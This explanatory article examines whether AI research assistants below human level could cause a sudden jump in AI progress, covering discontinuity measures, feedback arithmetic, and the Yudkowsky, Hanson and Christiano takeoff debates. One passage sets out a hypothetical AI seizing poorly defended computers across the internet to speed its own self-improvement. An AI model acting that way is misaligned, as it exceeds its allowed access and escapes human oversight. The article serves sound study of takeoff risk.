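# AI that helps with AI research before it is generally intelligent, and whether it could cause a sudden jump

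## What it means for AI to help research before it is general

Infrahuman AI is artificial intelligence that falls below human level overall, though it may exceed people at particular tasks. It contrasts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, including work it was not built for. A system well short of AGI may still be useful for AI research, meaning everything that goes into making better AI systems, from ideas and code to experiments, data and training runs.

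Unlike help with accounting or translation, help with AI research leads to a better AI system, which may then give more help in the next round. Researchers have argued since at least 2002 over whether this feedback loop would improve AI gradually or in a sudden jump. The jump could come before AGI if AI that is still weaker than people in most respects is strong enough in the few abilities that research needs.

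### The word "infrahuman"

Merriam-Webster dates the adjective *infrahuman* to 1847 and defines it as "less or lower than human", with primates as the usual example. Its use for AI goes back at least to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky distinguished three grades of AI below the human level. Tool-level AI does what its programmers directly specify, or learns within a single domain. Prehuman AI shows some mind-like behaviour but has no significant share of human intelligence. Infrahuman AI has an intelligence "of the same basic character as human intelligence, but substantially inferior" overall, though it may excel in a few domains where its design gives it an advantage.

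Yudkowsky proposed judging whether an AI has reached the infrahuman grade by whether people who talk to it recognise a mind. His infrahuman AI is therefore already a general mind, though a weak one. The broader sense of "infrahuman" does not require generality, so it would include a system that wrote excellent software but could do little else, even though that system would fail Yudkowsky's test.

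Writers also apply the word to single skills. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, grades a system within one domain against the people who build or operate it. For example, chess programs in 1986 were infrahuman compared with a human master because they could play some surprising moves but were definitely weaker. By 1991 a program on a home computer could compete with a strong amateur, by 2006 programs always won, and by about 2016 human advice no longer improved their play. The choice of comparison matters for research because a system that programs better than most people may still program worse than the engineers at a leading AI company, whom it would have to help.

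### Uneven ability

Arbital advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests a human balance of skills, as if a system about as good as a person at conversation would also be about as good at arithmetic. No computer has ever had that balance. Similarly, a system that is "below human level overall" can be superhuman at writing code and poor at choosing research questions worth pursuing.

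Yudkowsky expected AI to become good at programming early, because evolution never prepared people to program. He compared the human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex. An AI system with something like a sense organ for code might beat people at programming while remaining well behind them in general. He also gave the example of optimising compilers, which translate human-written code into fast machine instructions. A compiler works without any model of what the code is for, yet programmers long ago handed most of this work over to compilers because they are quick and never get bored. Current language models learned to program differently, from large bodies of text and code, but they too can improve on part of their makers' work without matching them in general.

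The value of such help depends on the rest of the research process. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, cautions that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the work. This is an example of partial automation, in which AI does some of the tasks in a research process and people do the others. Any task that does not speed up can become a bottleneck that limits the speed of the whole process.

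### Three stages of help

At the assistant stage, an AI system writes and corrects code, looks things up and analyses results, while a researcher decides each next step. At the stage of supervised projects, a person gives the system a question, and the system does everything from designing the experiment to writing up the result, which the person then reviews. At full automation, the system does all of AI research, including deciding which questions to pursue and how to use the available compute, the processing power needed to train AI, run it and test ideas. The boundaries between these stages are blurred, and one laboratory may be at different stages in different kinds of work.

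Yudkowsky drew up a similar scale in 2002 for an AI that works on its own program alongside its programmers. At the lowest level, the AI adds nothing beyond what a compiler would. At the next, it improves a handful of components, too few to speed up the project noticeably. It then takes over a significant portion of the work, though the programmers' creativity still drives almost all the progress. At the highest level, the AI and the programmers make the same kind of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time for it. Yudkowsky deliberately ended the scale there, remarking that the obvious next steps were for the AI to equal and then exceed the human contribution. His scale includes assistance and supervised projects but stops before full automation.

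The best public evidence on where a leading company stands comes from METR, which spent about eleven weeks in 2026 with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR heard at Anthropic that research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, but saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also describes human researchers as controlling the process. These accounts place Anthropic mostly at the assistant stage in autumn 2026.

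The question of whether infrahuman AI could cause a sudden jump concerns AI that assists researchers or works on projects under their supervision. It is easy to overlook because full automation is a more dramatic milestone and a more natural point for a warning. METR (2026) wrote that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, among other faults, missed the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated.

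### What counts as a sudden jump

People who argue about sudden jumps often mean different things by the phrase. The strictest meaning is a discontinuity, a single step that brings many years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, made this measurable. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate.

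AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which amounts to this:

size in years = (gain since the last reading ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last reading

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a burst of progress after a long standstill does not count if it only catches up with the old trend. AI Impacts records discontinuities of ten years or more and calls those of a hundred years or more large. Even ten-year discontinuities are rare in the history of technology.

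AI Impacts' first illustration was computer chess. In the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another, AI Impacts saw a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. Its later *Historic trends in chess AI* reduces the jump to four years and dates it to 2008. Part of the jump came from the test itself, since the association moved some programs to faster computers at about the time that a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists that kept their old hardware also jumped, so the new program accounts for some of the jump too.

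A discontinuity is a single large jump in progress. It differs from a change of rate, in which progress becomes faster from some date on without such a jump. On a hypothetical index of AI ability that has been rising by 10 points a year, a new system that adds 60 points at once is a six-year discontinuity. If the index instead starts rising by 20 points a year, only the rate has changed, and each year brings as much progress as two years did before. After six years, the index reaches the same height in both cases, provided that it went back to rising by 10 points a year after the jump, but people get more warning when the rise is gradual. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a change of rate.

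Sharp changes in a technology's pace of progress often coincide with sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 38 technological trends that AI Impacts had examined. Fifteen of them changed pace sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a sudden jump. Grace called this a quick observation in need of checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

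Progress can also be very fast and still smooth if its rate keeps rising. Suppose the index gains 10 points in one year, then 20, 40, 80 and 160. The fifth year brings sixteen years of progress at the original rate, yet every reading lies on a curve that an observer could have extrapolated after the third year. AI Impacts similarly argues that a feedback loop in AI research, in which each step makes the next a little faster, is not strictly a discontinuity, but would look much like one to the people living through it if it sped up soon enough.

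Whether a period of fast progress counts as a discontinuity depends on the curve one fits to the past. Grace gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was around 400 years ahead of the trend if the trend was a straight line or a steady exponential. But British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that.

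A jump in the third sense is a sudden change in consequences while ability rises smoothly. AI Impacts observes that even if boats improve a little every year, there will be one year in which they can first reach the next island. Grace found a real case in the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aircraft then became steadily faster, but they could not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919 at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. The range of aircraft had grown slowly, but once it was long enough, many years of gains in speed showed up in the record all at once. Something similar might happen with a research system whose reliability rises slowly until, one month,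 its users can leave it to run a project overnight.

### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. Most disputes about it concern speed. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) describes a slow takeoff as one in which AI moves very gradually from below human intelligence to human level and then beyond it. Matthew Barnett's survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* shows that more exact definitions measure different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano bases his definition on economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a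 single year.

The choice of definition determines whether the effects of AI below human level are counted. Bostrom starts measuring when a system is roughly at human level, so he excludes any earlier acceleration. Christiano's definition includes the years before that, when weaker systems may already be changing the economy.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. The idea comes from I. J. Good's thesis of an "intelligence explosion". As Yudkowsky restates it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, that version could build a smarter one still, and this could continue until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence.

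In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human knowledge improves itself weakly, because what people know helps them learn more but doesn't change the brains that do the learning. Self-improvement is strong when it also improves whatever does the improving. AI research with help from AI below human level is a mixture of the two. A model speeds up the writing of experiment code, so researchers test more ideas. Some of those ideas go into the next model, which writes better code, but the researchers themselves don't change. Yudkowsky expected the effect to be small at first, because an AI responsible for only a few components can pass on its improvements only through those components.

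News reports often define recursive self-improvement more narrowly. The Indian Express defines it as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor with no human intervention, which would exclude everything at the assistant stage. The wider meaning suits the evidence better, because each improvement can help produce the next even when the loop is only partly automated. In Barnett's summary, Eric Drexler treats self-improvement as a continuum that runs from a whole world working on a system to a single system that improves only itself.

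Four views compete on where the loop leads.

- On the critical-threshold view, progress jumps once AI is good enough for each improvement to open the way to the next, as one domino can bring down a whole row if the spacing is right.
- On the gradual view, slightly weaker systems come first and already deliver most of the benefit, so no single system makes a large difference when it arrives.
- On the accelerating-loop view, feedback needs no threshold to become very fast, and some of the economic models behind METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* predict that it could compress many years of progress into months.
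- On the view that the loop dies down, each unit of improvement brings about less than one further unit, so AI help gives research a lift but never the self-sustaining acceleration whose possibility Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss in a METR note of July 2026.

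## The view that progress jumps when AI crosses a critical threshold

On the critical-threshold view, AI contributes little to AI research for a long time, until one more modest advance makes it contribute a great deal at once. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this view, which he set out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He had already argued for it in 2008 against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who doubted that a single AI project could outrun the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. "Foom" is their word for very fast self-improvement.

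### From a stall to self-sustaining improvement

An infrahuman system might be able to improve only some parts of its own design. For example, it might be good at rewriting slow code and tuning training settings but unable to invent a new training method. It would improve quickly at first, then slow down as it ran out of easy improvements to the parts it can work on. A better training method would make more improvements possible, but only people could supply one, so the system's progress would fall back to the pace of human research.

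Eventually people make the next advance, perhaps with the system's help, and the system can then work on a few more parts. If improving those parts allows further improvements that the system can also make, it no longer needs people to make the next advance.

The advance that takes AI past the threshold could be small. Suppose that each improvement makes 1.5 others of the same size possible on average. A system that can make 60% of them by itself makes 0.9 further improvements for each one, and the series dies out. If a new skill raises its share to 70%, each improvement leads to 1.05 more, and the series grows for as long as the opportunities last, even though the system still cannot make the other 30% by itself.

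Yudkowsky thought such a process could begin well below human ability. In the first path he listed in the 2008 debate, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is less clever than they are but works much faster. That mind passes the threshold, improves to the level of a very clever human, and only then understands intelligence well enough to begin its fastest improvement.

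### The arithmetic of feedback gain

The feedback gain, k, is the number of further units of improvement that one unit brings about. A first improvement of one unit leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. For k below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total improvement is therefore 2 times the first improvement when k is 0.5, 10 times when k is 0.9, and 100 times when k is 0.99. When k is 1, every round adds as much as the first, so the total grows without limit. When k is above 1, each round adds more than the one before. With a k of 1.1, the 25th round after the first adds about 11 times the original improvement.

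Yudkowsky's example of a low k in the debate is an optimising compiler that runs on its own source code. Once it is faster, it has time to find optimisations it missed before. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%, with the total approaching a limit of 25%. k is 0.2 in this example, so feedback adds only a quarter to the original gain.

Under this formula, progress jumps only if k rises a long way in one step, for instance from 0.5 to above 1. If k rises gradually from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the multiplier goes from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and researchers can see each improvement lead to more progress than the last. Defenders of the threshold view therefore need a separate reason to expect large steps in k. They also need the rounds to be short, because the formula does not include how long each one takes.

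### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky explains both points with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, produced in Chicago on December 2, 1942. In a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. Each added layer of uranium raised k because it gave neutrons more chances to hit an atom before leaving the pile. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so his team inserted rods that absorb neutrons and then drew one out in steps. After each earlier step, the neutron level rose and settled at a higher value. After the last step, a pull of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

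The pile had a k of only 1.0006, and the reaction grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from later decays. For the "prompt" neutrons alone, which fission releases immediately, k was 0.9946. If that figure had been 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The same distinction applies to AI research, where some steps take minutes and others take months. Rewriting code is quick, while large training runs, building chip factories and human review are slow. If k exceeds 1 only when the slow steps are included, progress sustains itself but at the pace of those steps. For a sudden jump, the quick steps must raise k above 1 by themselves. Yudkowsky's explosive scenario meets this condition because his AI improves by rewriting its software and gaining access to existing computers.

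Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy. Fermi's nuclear pile shows that a smooth process can have a threshold, but not that AI research has one. Fermi could also calculate where the pile's threshold was, which nobody can do for AI.

Paul Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a nuclear pile behaves very differently at a k of 0.999 than at 1.001. That is true, but at 0.999 the pile already multiplies every added neutron by a thousand, so the effect is large even below the threshold. His better answer was that he expected the mediocre stage to come a month before the great one, or possibly an hour, which would leave people little time to use the warning.

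### EURISKO

The main real example in this debate of a program that improved itself is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. His earlier program AM started with a few mathematical concepts and rules for judging what was interesting, and arrived at prime numbers. EURISKO could also change its rules. It applied its heuristics, or rules of thumb, to other heuristics, including the ones that made the changes. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat said that most of the conceptual work went into writing the heuristics in a form that let them change one another, usually without breaking them.

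EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game about space fleets. According to Stanford Magazine, the program worked through several hundred pages of rules and designed strange fleets. In one, damaged ships destroyed themselves so that the rest could manoeuvre better, and another relied on swarms of lightly armed ships. Lenat won the national tournament two years in a row, after which the organisers asked him, half-jokingly, not to come back.

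EURISKO then stalled, even though Lenat pruned its heuristics, because its changes led to too few further changes to keep the process going. Yudkowsky interpreted this as a k below 1. The program could modify itself at every level, but did so blindly or by simple rules. He thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities they would otherwise have to search.

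Lenat concluded that computers that know little cannot learn much, and went on to build Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. Hanson found this explanation plausible and argued against Yudkowsky that if knowledge matters more than design, an AI cannot leap ahead by redesigning itself.

Hanson's second case in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became extraordinarily productive. Hanson argued that the team fell short because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that a computer helps with only part of the work, and that a tool like the mouse cannot design a better version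 of itself.

Both readings fit both cases, because each man expected these projects to stall. EURISKO does show that a program that can rewrite itself may still stall. It is weak evidence for anything beyond that, since Lenat's pruning makes it hard to tell how much the program achieved alone, and enthusiasts who looked for an independent replication in 2009 found none. Lenat's diagnosis also applies less to current systems. Language models learn broad knowledge from text, so a self-improving program built on one would not stall for the reason he gave.

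### Why there might be no middle course

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off, based on a comparison with evolution and human technology. Natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains then stayed roughly the same while technology grew exponentially. In both cases, whatever did the improving hardly changed. A self-improving AI would feed its results back into the improver, as an investor might use the interest on a bond to buy more bonds. Total receipts rise in a straight line (y = m·t) if the investor spends the interest, but exponentially (dy/dt = m·y) if the investor reinvests it, because growth then depends on what has already accumulated.

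AI research has several layers, from problem-solving skill up to the algorithms behind it. Yudkowsky argued in the debate that once an AI uses its skill to improve those algorithms, progress should either die out or explode. Steady progress at a pace comfortable for people would require one exact law of diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. In 2013 he allowed that some systems might improve slowly and steadily, but he expected the range of such systems to be narrow and any system in it to be drifting towards an explosion.

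The argument is weaker while people do much of the work, because steady progress then needs no coincidence. Their work keeps progress going when k is below 1, and their pace limits how fast it goes. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that researchers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. Language models have largely taken that path so far. He ruled out the same smooth progress at a later stage, with researchers pushing an AI past the level of a very clever human without causing an explosion.

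Yudkowsky argues that an AI could pass the threshold while still being a worse designer than human computer scientists. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of brains, so a designer can be very stupid and still succeed if it makes enough attempts. An AI that fell between natural selection and human computer scientists would have worse ideas than the scientists but far more of them, and unlike natural selection, it could use each improvement in its next search.

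He also describes the opposite possibility, in which mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice. AI would then contribute little to its own design until it could do real computer science, and people would have to develop it to that point. His median estimate was that an explosion takes much more than a better compiler but significantly less than a fast AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme human ability. He says this estimate rests mostly on ignorance. It allows for a jump from AI below human level but gives little reason to predict one from any particular system.

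### Bostrom's recalcitrance and crossover

Nick Bostrom described the same process with two quantities. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the fourth chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, from people and from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Crossover is the point beyond which most of the system's improvement comes from its own actions.

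Suppose people supply 90 units of effort and the AI supplies 10. Doubling the AI's contribution raises total effort by only 10%, but if the shares were reversed, it would raise total effort by 90%. This is why Bostrom expected progress to speed up sharply after crossover. However, crossover does not guarantee a k above 1. If recalcitrance rises faster than the system's ability, progress slows even when the system does all the work.

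Useful tools can be very far from crossover. The guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom placed crossover after human level. To reach it before human level, an AI system would have to do most of the work of AI research while remaining weaker than people at much else.

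Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low near human level for three reasons. Researchers might lack only one last insight, an AI that had just learned to read could absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy far more hardware. The guide argued that an AI would probably use up such resources on its way to human level. This has proved right for reading. Language models learn from vast amounts of internet text long before they reach human-level general ability, so they will not make a sudden gain from it later. The guide also argued that a single last insight rarely transforms a large technology, and that there was no special reason to expect one in AI.

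### One insight and a large stock of compute

That last insight could produce a jump without any feedback loop, even if the AI that helped find it cannot improve itself. Companies build up large amounts of compute and run imperfect methods on it. If one of them then finds a much better method, perhaps because AI assistants made it easy to test thousands of ideas, it can run that method on machines it already owns.

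In the debate, Yudkowsky defines an insight as knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. An insight is more valuable when it runs on more hardware. Yudkowsky compares this to paying a million dollars to make all of a company's processes 1% better, which is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million but an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion.

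More compute can also turn a stalled system into a self-sustaining one. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more. If ten thousand times the compute makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement would also run on the added compute and so lead to more further improvements, which could raise k above 1, as adding bricks did in the pile.

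The jump from a single insight can be measured in years of usual progress. Suppose better hardware and methods together have been making the compute behind the best models four times as effective each year. An insight that made compute ten times as effective would then bring 1.7 years of progress at once, and a hundredfold gain would bring 3.3 years. The gain would have to be about a millionfold to reach ten years, the threshold AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. Christiano predicted in 2022 that new ways of using very large models would cut the compute needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, rather than a hundred. Hanson likewise expected many narrow insights and a few with wide scope. The calculation understates the jump, though, if the insight brings an ability that the old methods could not have reached with any amount of compute.

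The jump would be larger if the insight came after a long delay. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that people may spend long periods looking in the wrong direction while hardware accumulates. AI assistants could shorten the delay by letting researchers try more directions, so less hardware would have accumulated by the time they found the insight.

### Chimpanzees and humans

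The main historical argument for a threshold in ability comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago. Their brains have broadly the same anatomy, though the human brain is about four times as large. Both species evolved through the same slow process of natural selection. Yet humans build nuclear plants and spacecraft, and chimpanzees cannot build even crude versions of them.

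Evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, yet the resulting abilities also let them do physics and metallurgy. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a mind can bring a huge range of new abilities at once. If he is right, AI developers might make such a change without expecting much from it.

In 2008 he called this only a light suggestion of a threshold. He noted in the debate that a few million years are long enough for many separate adaptations, so the human advantage could be the sum of a long series of changes. He was more confident that brains did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to human level, because later steps in human evolution did not take ten times as long as earlier ones.

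Christiano replied that evolution selected for reproductive success rather than useful minds. A chimpanzee slightly better at passing on knowledge may have no more offspring than its neighbours. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him as saying that evolution changes smoothly on the measure it optimises but can change very rapidly on others. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they would pick up a weak form of any useful ability as soon as it appeared, and usefulness should rise much more smoothly than it did in evolution.

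Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended this reply with an analogy. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra to work on relativity will learn it unusually fast. The physicist's progress in algebra shows a sudden jump, but only because the physicist had not been trying to learn algebra before.

In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that what evolution selected for does not change what is possible. He argued that natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so there must be a short route from a chimpanzee-like mind to one that can learn almost anything. He said Christiano had explained why AI might develop differently, but had not described a kind of AI that would be general enough to transform the economy yet too limited to go much further. He thought it very plausible that AI would become general at a cruder stage than apes did. But developers could then give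 that crude mind a hundred times the compute, which evolution could never do for an early human.

The dispute turns partly on why other animals lack culture. Ngo divided his credence among three explanations.

- **The usefulness of culture rises abruptly (40%).** If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through ten animals on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through twenty. This is the same arithmetic as for k, and it favours a threshold.
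- **Evolution selected for it poorly (45%).** Language needs both a speaker and a listener, while selection acts mainly on individuals. This favours Christiano.
- **The mental skills behind it are complex (15%).** They may have taken a long time to evolve.

Ngo gave a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture throughout, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. A commenter pointed out that if Christiano's argument needs both claims to be true, he is probably wrong. But Ngo became only slightly more inclined to expect a fast takeoff, because after so many steps of argument he was no longer sure they were discussing the right question. Shah denied that Christiano's argument requires developers to be so thorough, because even clumsy developers select for usefulness, which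 evolution did not do.

AI may also be unable to repeat the human jump, because language and writing let people build on what others had learned, and AI trained on human text starts with much of that benefit. Yudkowsky considers this objection and suggests that people may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, since they cannot copy a complete skill from one brain to another, whereas AI systems might be able to copy skills between themselves. He concedes that the first 1% could still bring most of the gain.

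A newer version of the argument compares AI training with evolution. Evolution produced humans who could learn, and they then gained abilities through learning far faster than evolution could have provided them. Training might similarly produce a faster learning process inside an AI. Quintin Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

Even if the chimpanzee argument is sound, it has little bearing on research assistants below human level. It concerns the arrival of general intelligence, so it implies a jump at about that point. Such assistants would matter mainly by helping people reach general intelligence sooner.

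### Thresholds other than self-improvement

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), conceded in 2022 that self-improvement might not be the threshold that matters. He expected the jump at whichever threshold AI reaches first, which could be the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, the one for self-improvement, or one that nobody has foreseen. He thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque model, which is what current AI is. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had earlier conflated the different thresholds.

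The concession makes the view harder to test. Even if AI improves itself for years with a k below 1, Soares can still expect a jump from another source, and nobody can measure how close an unforeseen threshold is.

His colleague Rob Bensinger gave reasons to expect thresholds in science generally. Scientific understanding often comes suddenly, with many things making sense at once. Founding a new field is a step from nothing to something, and one new field can open up others. Humans also used the same mental abilities for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, without evolving separately for each, and these fields appeared within a few centuries of each other. Bensinger inferred that an AI able to do one science would soon be able to do the rest, so it would cross many thresholds at about the same time.

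Clicks in understanding are common, but most change one field and leave the overall pace of research much as it was. Bensinger's case therefore depends on many clicks arriving together, which requires research ability to be general. He said he would be extremely surprised by a method that produced human-level AI for astrophysics but not for biochemistry. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the debate, comparing human-quality research in a single field to an economy that can manufacture only toasters. If they are right, AI cannot match people at all of AI research while remaining far below them elsewhere. Infrahuman AI could then cause a jump only by raising k above 1 through the sheer quantity of lesser work, or by helping people find the missing insight.

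## The view that slightly weaker systems come first and smooth the path

Paul Christiano set out the best-known version of the gradual view in 2018. He expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously and still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about the years before very powerful AI exists, when AI below human level would help with research.

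### Christiano's argument

The argument has three premises.

1. A slightly worse version of an AI system is easier to build, so somebody can build it earlier.
2. The slightly worse version is almost as useful. It would speed up growth or strengthen an army nearly as much.
3. Somebody will build it as soon as it is worth the cost.

On this view, weaker systems will have changed the world before the strongest one arrives. For example, Christiano expected AI to raise the world economy's growth to about 50% a year before raising it to 100%. He thought the gap would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

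The view assumes that somebody will build the weaker system because it would be profitable. Christiano considered a company that can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, since its owners would have had six months of enormous profits.

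Most arguments for a jump imply that the weaker version would be of little use, and Christiano gave similar answers to several of them. If AI becomes powerful only once it is general enough to learn anything, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get that generality early, so the first general systems will be weak. By the time AI replaces the last people in a process, those people will be adding only modestly to the output, so replacing them should not cause a jump. If powerful AI will spread through the economy much faster than today's software does, less powerful AI should spread at a speed somewhere between the two.

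Christiano thought this kind of reasoning had a very good record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But he thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or could not for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then suddenly started. A company that kept AI out of its laboratories for security reasons and later let it in all at once would be a small version of this. A jump in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would also move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

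### Why a "slow" takeoff brings larger effects sooner

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and this definition also serves as a test of his view. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise any growing economy that doubled in a year would pass, because the four years ending with that year would also include a doubling. Christiano expected the same pattern at lower speeds, with a doubling in eight years before the first doubling in two.

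The test measures how much warning there is in economic growth, which is different from whether growth is smooth. If yearly growth rises from 3% to 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and then 100%, output grows by a factor of 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.25 × 1.50, or about 2.2, in the four years before the final year, so takeoff is slow by this test. If growth instead stays at 3% for two years and then rises to 10%, 30% and 100%, output grows by only about 50% in the four years before the final year, so takeoff is fast, even though no single system caused a jump.

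Christiano expected this "slow" takeoff to last only a few years, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale. AI Impacts, which compares the two definitions, notes that the criteria for takeoff are generally ambiguous.

Christiano's slow takeoff also means that AI has larger effects sooner. He describes a fast takeoff as one in which weaker systems matter little compared with the strongest one, and economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the world before the strongest system arrives. If that system arrives on the same date in both cases, AI has had more effect by then in the slow takeoff.

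Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later than those who expect a fast one, so the large effects they predict may also come later. He is right about calendar dates, but this does not refute Christiano's claim about the order of events. That claim implies a period, probably of years, in which AI that cannot yet do everything noticeably speeds up the development of better AI.

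### AI research as ordinary work

In 2022 Christiano applied this thinking to AI research. Improving AI is one human activity among many, so an AI that was about as good as people at everything would be about as good at AI research too. Since AI's abilities are uneven, he guessed that it would be better than people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it was better than them at AI research. He said he had made the range up and was only 50% confident in it.

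If he is right, companies will already be using AI to do remarkable things in many other kinds of work by the time it can do most AI research. AI research will by then be a very important part of the economy and attract a large share of talent and investment.

AI would take over some parts of a research project while people continued to add value in others. The pace of research would therefore rise continuously but still quickly, over years rather than decades. Christiano also expected the improvements to resemble ordinary research results, such as a better network design or training method. Firms can learn these from one another, which makes it harder for any one firm to pull far ahead. He thought Yudkowsky's picture involved a different kind of improvement, which firms could not learn from one another.

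Christiano put less weight on the point where the feedback gain, k, passes 1. He expected that to happen well before takeoff, while progress was still slow but accelerating. An observer could then estimate the speed of takeoff from how fast human-driven research was already moving.

Suppose, for example, that people produce one unit of AI progress a year, while AI's contribution starts at an eighth of a unit and doubles each year. Total annual progress over five years is then 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 units. AI's contribution matches people's in the fourth year and exceeds it in the fifth, when the total rises by half.

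Christiano guessed that AI at this stage would take about a year to become twice as useful. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. He pointed out that human culture should overtake biological evolution when it becomes as fast as evolution, without first becoming infinitely fast.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI progress well enough to make such estimates. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, or how much results improve at the same level of spending.

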